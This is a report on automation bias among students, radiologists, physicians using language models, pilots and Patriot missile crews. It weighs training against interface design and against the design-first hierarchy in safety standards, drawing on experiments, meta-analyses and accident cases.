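Skitka's second experiment tested several instructions on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check what the aid told them, and a second group was told that they had to check. A third group also had to check, but first heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

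Ordering students to check made no significant difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or a partner. Students who were told about the two errors did better, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told they could check and 3.31 among those told only that they had to. No measure reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also concluded in a journal article that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A related study at NASA found automation bias among pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

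The briefing contradicts Parasuraman and Manzey if "prevented" means reduced, but not if it means eliminated. It cut commission errors by about a third, but the students who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The briefing may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind the student to check, whereas nothing appears when the aid misses an event.

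Later research strongly supports the review's claim about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was correct. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Skill at reading mammograms reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but even the most skilled radiologists misrated many mammograms that they could probably have rated correctly alone.

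### Practising with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training that let students see the aid fail and then find out what they had missed, which none of Skitka's briefings did. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. When a valve or sensor failed, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and suggested a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record one value every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that appeared at random.

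All the students first practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session. They then learned to use the aid and were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten, and after each round of practice the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults.

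The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

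The difference on the first fault is large even for such a small experiment. The percentages correspond to two of 11 students and eight of 10. Practice with missed alarms also led students to open about a third more readings per minute between alarms.

By the second fault, the students who had only heard a warning had caught up. One real failure seems to have taught them what the others had learned in practice. The training helped by letting the first failure happen where it could do no harm. This matters because good aids seldom fail. If an aid misses one fault in 500 and its operator deals with two faults a week, the first miss will come after nearly five years on average, and it may cause an accident.

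However, practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow the false diagnosis. Both groups had been opening only about 60% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. Students who caught the false diagnosis had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

With 23 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion experiment from 2006, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice, and the pattern was reversed. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent. The finding about silent periods came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside the later experiment, where the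 researchers predicted that the effect would be specific to the type of failure practised and found that it was.

The students' behaviour was reasonable, because an aid's alarm can be unreliable even if its diagnoses are good. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to distinguish between functions, since an operator who distrusted everything after one failure would lose much of the aid's benefit. The disadvantage is that an instructor has to stage failures of every function that matters.

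Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested how long the benefit lasts. They told 88 students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was false. Every student then received five or twenty correct diagnoses, and finally a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not previously seen the aid fail followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

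The students slowly regained trust in the aid after the early failure, but they kept checking its diagnoses more than students who had not seen a failure. Over two hours, they opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the other group. So a single failure can affect how much people check for longer than it affects their trust. But two hours is a short time, and the second failure was of the same kind as the first. An airline or a power company would need to know whether the habit lasts through months of correct advice.

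### Looking without seeing

Getting operators to check is not enough if they don't take in what they see. In the experiment with missed alarms, about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that refuted it. The proportion was higher in an experiment with 56 students by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, where 11 of the 18 who followed a false diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it.

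Students who caught the false diagnosis spent much longer than usual on each reading. Those who opened the contradictory readings but followed the diagnosis anyway spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had probably kept up the routine of checking without paying attention to the results.

This experiment also tested a design remedy, letting the aid do less. One version only displayed a diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and a third carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed it. Students were about as likely to follow the false diagnosis in all three versions, although doing more of the work themselves did preserve their skill in controlling the system by hand.

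Reichenbach and colleagues examined the problem more directly by stopping their simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asking what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and still accepted the diagnosis, and that student could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

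The airline pilots who looked at the name of the wrong cruise mode and did nothing may have made a similar error, although some of them may not have known what the mode did. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the students, who had practised interpreting the readings.

Across the two spacecraft experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. Training that persuaded everyone to open every reading could therefore have prevented at most 13 of these errors. The other 16 students needed to notice that the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Instructors could teach operators to state, before opening a reading, what it should be if the diagnosis is right, so that a conflicting value is more likely to surprise them. Designers could have the display compare the expected and actual values and mark any conflict. Neither experiment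 tested these measures, but both are aimed at helping operators notice conflicts, which another instruction to check is not.

### Physicians with a course in AI

Physicians who consult a language model have a harder task than the students did, because a patient's symptoms seldom show that a diagnosis is wrong as clearly as a flow meter does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

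Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know the physicians' groups scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

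The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than this average suggests. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores fell by about 40 points on each flawed case.

Twenty hours of training did not remove the bias, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. The trial also compared flawed advice with correct advice and had no group without advice, so some of the lost points may reflect the absence of good help on three cases rather than harm from the errors.

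A related trial shows how much that help can improve diagnostic reasoning. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports on 58 physicians who had also trained in using AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources (an adjusted difference of 27.5 points). Both groups spent about the same time on each case. However, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

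So these physicians must often have rejected good advice or never obtained it. A course that only made them more suspicious could have lowered their scores further. Physicians need to tell good advice from bad, which is harder to teach than general caution.

The training may not explain the 27.5-point gain, although a similar American trial without a training course found almost no gain. In that trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians with and without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a score of 74% without the model, the American physicians had much less to gain than the Pakistani physicians, who scored 42.6%.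 The two trials were also in different countries and health systems. Only a trial that randomly assigned both the course and access to the model could separate the effect of training from these differences.

### A rating beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next changed what trained physicians saw. Their 72 participants had at least 10 hours of structured training in using a language model, according to Decentrialz's listing of the trial. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and the researchers again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived by averaging the ratings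 of three language models from different families.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with additions to their display scored 7.6 points higher than those without them. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small or substantial. Both groups had training, so the difference came from the display.

Skitka's "Verify" prompt was also a change to the display, but it had no effect, probably because it appeared beside every instruction and so didn't help students tell the right ones from the wrong ones. A traffic light that changes from case to case can help a physician see which recommendation deserves a closer look. The benchmark figure, like the prompt, was the same for every case, so it probably contributed less than the light. However, the trial tested them only together.

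The traffic light is itself an automated aid, and physicians can rely on it too much. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis might discourage a check they would otherwise have made. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, because models that learned from similar material can share a misconception, and then all three might approve the same mistake.

Courses in using language models could follow the spacecraft experiments by giving physicians practice cases in which the advice is wrong, then showing them what they missed. In some cases the advice should contain a false diagnosis, and in others it should omit a dangerous disease, because practice with one kind of failure may not protect against the other. None of the three Pakistani trials compared such practice with an ordinary course. It would probably help, but covering every kind of failure would be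 difficult because instructors can stage only those that somebody has thought of. The spacecraft aid could fail only in its alarm or its diagnosis, whereas a language model can also misstate a dose, invent a reference or overlook an allergy.

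## What can training do that a better interface cannot?

Designers and instructors can prepare only for failures that somebody has thought of. When something else goes wrong, the operator has to work out what to do, and training can help with that in ways that no display can. Training also teaches people what a display means and gives them the manual skills to take over from the automation. Its main weaknesses are that it often prepares people only for the drill they practised, and that they forget what they learned.

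Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, that checklists will eventually prove inadequate because advanced aircraft can be in more states than anyone can search through. For the same reason, a designer cannot provide the right display for every state. Hancock and colleagues would rather have pilots learn to solve problems flexibly, though they acknowledge that this ability is hard to train and to measure.

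A display is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what it means, like the nine Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the name of the wrong cruise mode and did nothing. Some skills also have to be learned before they are needed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automated systems may be relying on skills people learned by running older systems by hand. They ask what would happen if pilots learned to fly only with automated controls, and those controls failed during a landing. Such a pilot couldn't land even with a better display that showed exactly what was wrong.

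### Patriot missile crews

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years with Patriot, an Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

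When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for anything else. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system, and it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but could not persuade the people responsible for the system or its training.

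During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. After that, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Then electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire without another order, and the first available one did. Its missile hit the F-18 while searching for the reported ballistic missile.

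The order to move the launchers from standby to ready was an unsafe intervention, since leaving them on standby would have harmed nobody. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do in that mode. Training could have taught the director that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode, but not which mode the batteries were in that night. Both facts would have mattered much less if firing had required a separate command, and Hawley criticises the design for giving operators so few points at which they could influence an engagement.

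But the Army had to use the system it had, and it needed automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so its crews had to know when the system was likely to be wrong. Their training had not taught them this. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. Crews qualified for duty by carrying out procedures correctly, and Hawley considers crews trained this way as brittle as the software. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", because nobody in the control station can tell when to overrule it.

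Hawley's remedy combines training with changes to the system. He argues that the Army should accept that Patriot makes mistakes and let crews learn from experience when to trust it. Their training should be hands-on and include "tough cases" that stretch their understanding. Developers should also test a system with expert operators while they can still change it. In the usual military programme, most of the serious evaluation happens when the design is nearly finished, so crews are left with the problems it reveals.

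The Army adopted some of this. It added oversight of decisions to fire, included situations like those of 2003 in its training, and taught trainees to question the system's classification of a target. However, it did not lengthen the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents kept happening in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. So the Patriot case is good evidence that rote training fails, but it doesn't prove that deeper training would succeed. Hawley himself thinks people are very poor at supervising this kind of automation, and says it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex system reliably.

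Patriot soldiers also thought that knowledge of the system mattered most. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Poor awareness of the system's mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score.

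That last result is odd, because Hawley reports that over-reliance on the system contributed heavily to the 2003 shootdowns. Training since then may have reduced the problem, or the soldiers may have underestimated it. The system's technical specialists, who probably knew it best, worried more about automation bias than the others did. This favours the second explanation, although the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

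### Drills and surprises

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented in the form they knew from training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arrived in an unfamiliar form. They evidently knew the responses, so teaching the responses again would not have addressed the problem. According to Geven, ordinary drills never let pilots practise recognising an emergency, because the pilots already know which one is coming.

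Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, measured the effect of surprise more closely. In an aerodynamic stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets, then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, in varying order. For the surprise stall, the researchers told the pilots that they were starting an experiment on sensory illusions, then asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began.

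| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Pushed firmly enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

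No pilot met more of these criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. All of them still recovered safely, losing an average of about 1,700 feet when surprised and 1,500 feet when not. The surprised pilots were looking away from their instruments when the stall began, so distraction may account for part of the difference. The practice was also short, and half of the pilots did not push firmly or long enough even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues accept that fully trained pilots might cope better with surprise.

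Annemarie Landman's group then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots learned to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type few of them knew well. Ten had predictable practice, in which the researchers told them which failure was coming and how to respond, and they mostly repeated the same run several times before moving to the next. The other ten also practised for about 30 minutes, but the failures alternated, and their timing, their side and the wind varied. Before each new pair of runs, the researchers told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

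In the main test, the right engine lost more than half its thrust on take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. All the pilots had practised with each kind of failure, but not with both together, and nobody had shown them how to land in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the others lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made things worse because the good engine was already pushing the aircraft to one side.

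This is a very large effect for half an hour of practice, although with ten pilots in each group the true advantage could be between about 27 and 86 percentage points. The pilots were tested the same day, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. When the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low, a failure neither group had practised, the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with unequal thrust, without making them better at dealing with unexpected events in general.

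During practice, the pilots with varied runs took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the wrong one. The Army made a similar mistake when it treated correct drills as proof that a Patriot crew was ready. It would be safer to judge a course by a test that the trainees have not rehearsed.

### How quickly skills fade

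Skills learned in even a well-designed course will fade if people don't use them. Burian, Dismukes and Barshi (2003) noted in *Overview of the Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project* that pilots practise emergency procedures twice a year or less and rarely need them in between.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. That drop would take an average trainee to about the eighth percentile of the original group. Performance fell less on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks that required speed than on those that required accuracy.

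A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who did not use a skill lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. On these averages, a pilot who practises a procedure every six months will have lost nearly half of the gain in accuracy by the next session.

But results vary a lot around these averages. Another meta-analysis, limited to training relevant to organisations, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell trained people to run a control task and found no general decline after eight months. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) finds faults in the design, measurement and analysis of such studies, and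 concludes that nobody can yet say definitively how much skill survives disuse. The figure of six and a half months therefore supports scheduling refresher training, but it doesn't reliably predict when a particular crew will need it.

Supervising automation lets skills fall into disuse even in operators who work every day, because they don't practise what the automation does for them. In 2014 Casner and three colleagues tested this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. But when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the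 published heading.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings. Every pilot noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters, which were working. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better than the rest, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

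Casner's team had no earlier measurements of these pilots, so the study can't show directly that they had got worse. But the pattern fits the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, in which mental skills faded faster than physical ones. It also suggests that airlines could use refresher time better by having pilots practise navigating and diagnosing faults as well as steering. Casner's team thought ordinary computer-based simulators might be enough for this, which would make frequent practice much cheaper.

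Pilots may also be able to maintain some of these skills on ordinary flights. Every two minutes or so, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots who follow the computer's actions rehearse the task in their heads as they watch. But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and pilots who find navigation difficult may be the ones who stop following what the computer is doing. Watching a system that almost never fails is dull, so telling pilots to pay attention is unlikely to be enough.

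### When more information does not help

Instead of teaching operators how automation works, designers can build automation that shows them. They call automation transparent if operators can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, argue that automation in nuclear plants has to be understandable and predictable to their operators. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a transparent display achieves that.

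In three experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested whether displays that reveal how automation works improve the performance of licensed crews in full-scale nuclear plant simulators. In the first two, the displays covered automation that controlled individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protective interlocks, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefits did not reappear.

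This may be because checking a whole procedure takes more knowledge. An operator who sees why an automatic controller has closed a valve can judge fairly easily whether it should have. To judge a procedure, the operator has to know what each step is for and what should come next, which they may not learn from a display that lists the steps. But the third experiment changed the style of the display as well as the scale of the automation, so either change could explain the result.

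Transparency does help in other settings. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much to see was no better than giving them a fixed amount. This is slightly discouraging for designers who hope to avoid clutter by letting operators call up information as needed, because operators may not know what information they are missing.

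In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that people tend not to examine the data thoroughly and do not always interpret it correctly. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which people working with automation far more capable than themselves felt they contributed too little, and so intervened more often than necessary. More information would not obviously fix that, but an instructor could at least warn operators about the temptation and have them practise leaving a working system alone.

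Alarms are the worst case of too much information, because operators have to attend to them. In July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut.

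No course can teach people to read, understand and act on an alarm every 2.4 seconds. The remedy for the flood is a design change that removes or groups alarms. But even with fewer alarms, the operators would still have had a false valve reading that no other alarm in the list could correct. Training might have helped by teaching them to stop working through the list and compare the flow into each vessel with the flow out. A display built around those flows, like the ecological displays of Vicente and Rasmussen, would make the comparison easier, but operators would have to learn to turn to it during an alarm flood.

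### What a clear interface does for training

The two remedies affect each other because a clear interface leaves operators less to learn, as Vicente's redesigned painkiller pump did for nurses. A confusing interface has exceptions that an instructor must teach, such as the rule that a Patriot launcher in automatic mode fires as soon as it is ready. Operators tend to forget such exceptions because they rarely encounter them.

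Forgetting makes each additional exception more costly than the last. Suppose an operator has to remember n exceptions and has time to practise s of them a month, so that each comes round every n/s months. Suppose also that the skill fades at a steady rate and would be gone after L months. On average, the operator is halfway between two sessions and has lost n/(2sL) of each exception. Over all n exceptions, the total loss is

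n × n/(2sL) = n²/(2sL).

Total forgetting rises with the square of the number of exceptions, as long as the operator practises each one again before forgetting it completely. If accuracy halves in six and a half months, L is 13. An operator who practises two exceptions a month and has 24 to remember will have lost 46% of each on average, the equivalent of forgetting 11 of them. If a redesign removes half of the exceptions, the average loss falls to 23%, the equivalent of forgetting fewer than three, so total forgetting falls by three-quarters with no extra training time.

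These numbers are only an illustration, because real skills do not fade at a constant rate and some exceptions matter far more than others. But the reasoning applies wherever practice time is limited, as it was for Patriot crews. It also suggests that designers should first remove the dangerous exceptions that come up too rarely for operators to keep in practice.

Redesign also frees time for lessons only training can provide. If Patriot had needed a separate command to fire, instructors would not have had to teach every tactical director what "ready" meant in each mode. They could have spent those hours on Hawley's tough cases, such as a false missile track on the radar.

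## Why do safety standards rank design above training, and is the ranking sound?

Safety standards for weapons, machinery and medical devices require designers to remove a hazard if they can, and to use training as the last option. The evidence supports this ranking for design changes that work whatever the operator does. It gives much less reason to prefer a new display to a good training course, because a display helps only an operator who notices and understands it.

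### Where training stands in current standards

The hierarchy of controls puts removing a hazard by design at the top and instructions, training and protective equipment at the bottom. Suppose the water in a guesthouse runs hot enough to scald. The owner could turn down the boiler, fit a valve that mixes in cold water, put up a sign, or warn each guest on arrival. Turning down the boiler protects guests even when they aren't paying attention.

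The best-known ranking comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as guards, administrative controls such as procedures and training, and protective equipment. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind such rankings. The first is that accidents come from exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard works best. The second is that people make mistakes, so measures that rely less on their behaviour are more dependable. The third is that the stronger measures are usually harder to design and introduce. Without the third assumption, there would be little need for a ranking, because everyone would already be choosing the best measure.

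Several standards contain a version of the hierarchy, including MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard; ISO 12100, on the design of machinery in general; ISO 14971, on risks from medical devices; and IEC 62366-1, on how easily and safely people can use those devices. The US rule on flight-deck equipment in airliners, 14 CFR 25.1302, takes a different approach.

| Text | Order of measures | Where training stands |
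|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023) | Eliminate the hazard; alter the design; add engineered features; add warning devices; use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | In the fifth and last group |
| ISO 12100 (2010) | Inherently safe design; safeguards; information for use | Outside the designer's three steps, among the measures left to the machine's user |
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Inherently safe design and manufacture; protective measures; information for safety and, where appropriate, training | In the third and last group |
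| IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) | The order in ISO 14971, applied to the user interface | In the last group |
| 14 CFR 25.1302 (2013) | None | Assumed, since the equipment must be safe for trained crews |

MIL-STD-882E is the strictest standard on training. It advises designers against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment when a hazard could have catastrophic or critical consequences.

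Under ISO 12100, a designer can't count operator training as one of the three steps. The designer's last step is information for use, which includes telling the buyer what training operators need. The buyer then has to provide that training. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 was the first to include training in its list, where it appears in the last group.

IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to test whether people can use a device safely. If participants receive training first, the manufacturer must specify the minimum time between the training and the test. This is sensible because a nurse who learned to use a pump this morning will probably do better than one who learned last spring.

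The flight-deck rule requires manufacturers to show that qualified crews trained on the equipment can use it safely. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously and, as far as practicable, help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected. An autopilot that responds in opposite ways to the same turn of a dial would be hard to defend under this rule. But a manufacturer can still assume too much about what trained pilots will do, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

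In the 1980s Wiener argued that certification should cover the prevention of human error, when in practice it covered only workload. In *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, Wiener (1993) complained that manufacturers analysed in detail how an aircraft's components might fail, but that no regulation required them to do the same for its crew. The FAA did not adopt 25.1302 until twenty years later.

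### What workplace accidents show

The broadest evidence for the ranking comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety interventions, found in searches that ended in July 2015. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when they did not depend on anyone's "decision-to-use". Workers must choose to use a hoist, for example, but a fixed cover over a saw blade protects everyone who works near it automatically.

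Training was one of the less effective approaches, and Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that it does not work on its own. Programmes that combined several measures across an organisation had moderate to strong effects, especially if they included engineering controls.

Only 16 of the 100 studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate. The interventions measured by number of individuals covered almost 32 million people, all but about 305,000 of them through two national measures. The reviewers could not check whether studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

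The comparison may also have been unfair to training. Many of the training programmes tried to reduce all injuries rather than address a particular hazard, and interventions of any kind did better when they were based on good evidence about the causes of injury. Some of the advantage of engineering may therefore come from being better targeted. A fairer test would compare a guard on a press with a course about the same press. The reviewers also describe the evidence on training as insufficient or limited, so it is safer to call training alone unproven than ineffective.

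*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covered 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. It found strong evidence that training changed how people worked, but insufficient evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. Robson and colleagues advised employers to continue training but not to expect large effects on health.

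Injuries are hard to study because most people, trained or not, go a year without one. In a 2015 survey cited by Dyreborg and colleagues, 2.9% of EU workers had had an accident at work within a year. At that rate, a simple one-year trial would need nearly 12,000 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in accidents, but only about 1,600 per group to detect a halving. Small trials could therefore easily miss a modest benefit from training but would be less likely to miss a large one. This supports ranking training below engineering without implying that training is useless.

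Robson and colleagues also excluded programmes in which they could not separate the effect of training from that of other measures. Their review therefore can't show whether training makes a better-designed machine safer to use. Under the standards, designers are mostly meant to use training in this way, as a supplement to better design.

More recent research has not settled the matter. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), prepared by the research institute RAND Europe, covers 53 reviews published since 2015. Twelve were mainly about education and training, and four about technology and engineering. The underlying studies were often poor, and some measured what workers knew but not whether fewer of them got hurt. Researchers may favour training for the same reason employers do, since a course is easier to arrange than a rebuilt machine.

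### Is a display more like a guard or a warning?

All these reviews concern worker health and safety, not operators misreading automated systems. A guard keeps a hand out of a press even when the worker isn't paying attention, but a light showing that a valve is open protects people only if someone acts on it.

MIL-STD-882E has no separate level for a display like this. The closest level is warning devices, which ranks fourth of five, just above training. Wiener similarly treats warnings as a middle line of defence, since they usually come after the error and can only stop it from becoming an accident.

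The *Human Factors Training Manual* from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, shows how much a warning depends on the people who hear it. Airliners have a system that sounds an alarm when they fly dangerously close to the ground. One airline ordered its crews to pull up immediately whenever it sounded. In the first year, crews did not pull up after 60% of the alarms, and they ignored 20% of the genuine ones. False alarms, including some at a cruising altitude of 37,000 feet, had made them doubt the system.

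The airline responded by changing the procedure. Crews at or above the minimum safe altitude could now check their position first, while those below it still had to pull up at once. The warning system therefore needed a better procedure to make up for its false alarms. Wiener still judged the warnings highly effective overall at preventing crashes into terrain, though nobody would be satisfied with a guard that failed one time in five.

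Escaping windshear allows a more direct comparison of training and design. Windshear is a sudden change of wind that can force a low-flying aircraft into the ground, and to escape it the pilot has to raise the nose as far as possible without stalling. Under one procedure, pilots learned to raise the nose until the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and then to hold it there. In Boeing's 757 and 767, a line on the display shows how far to raise the nose. In the Airbus A320, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the computer will stop the nose from rising too far.

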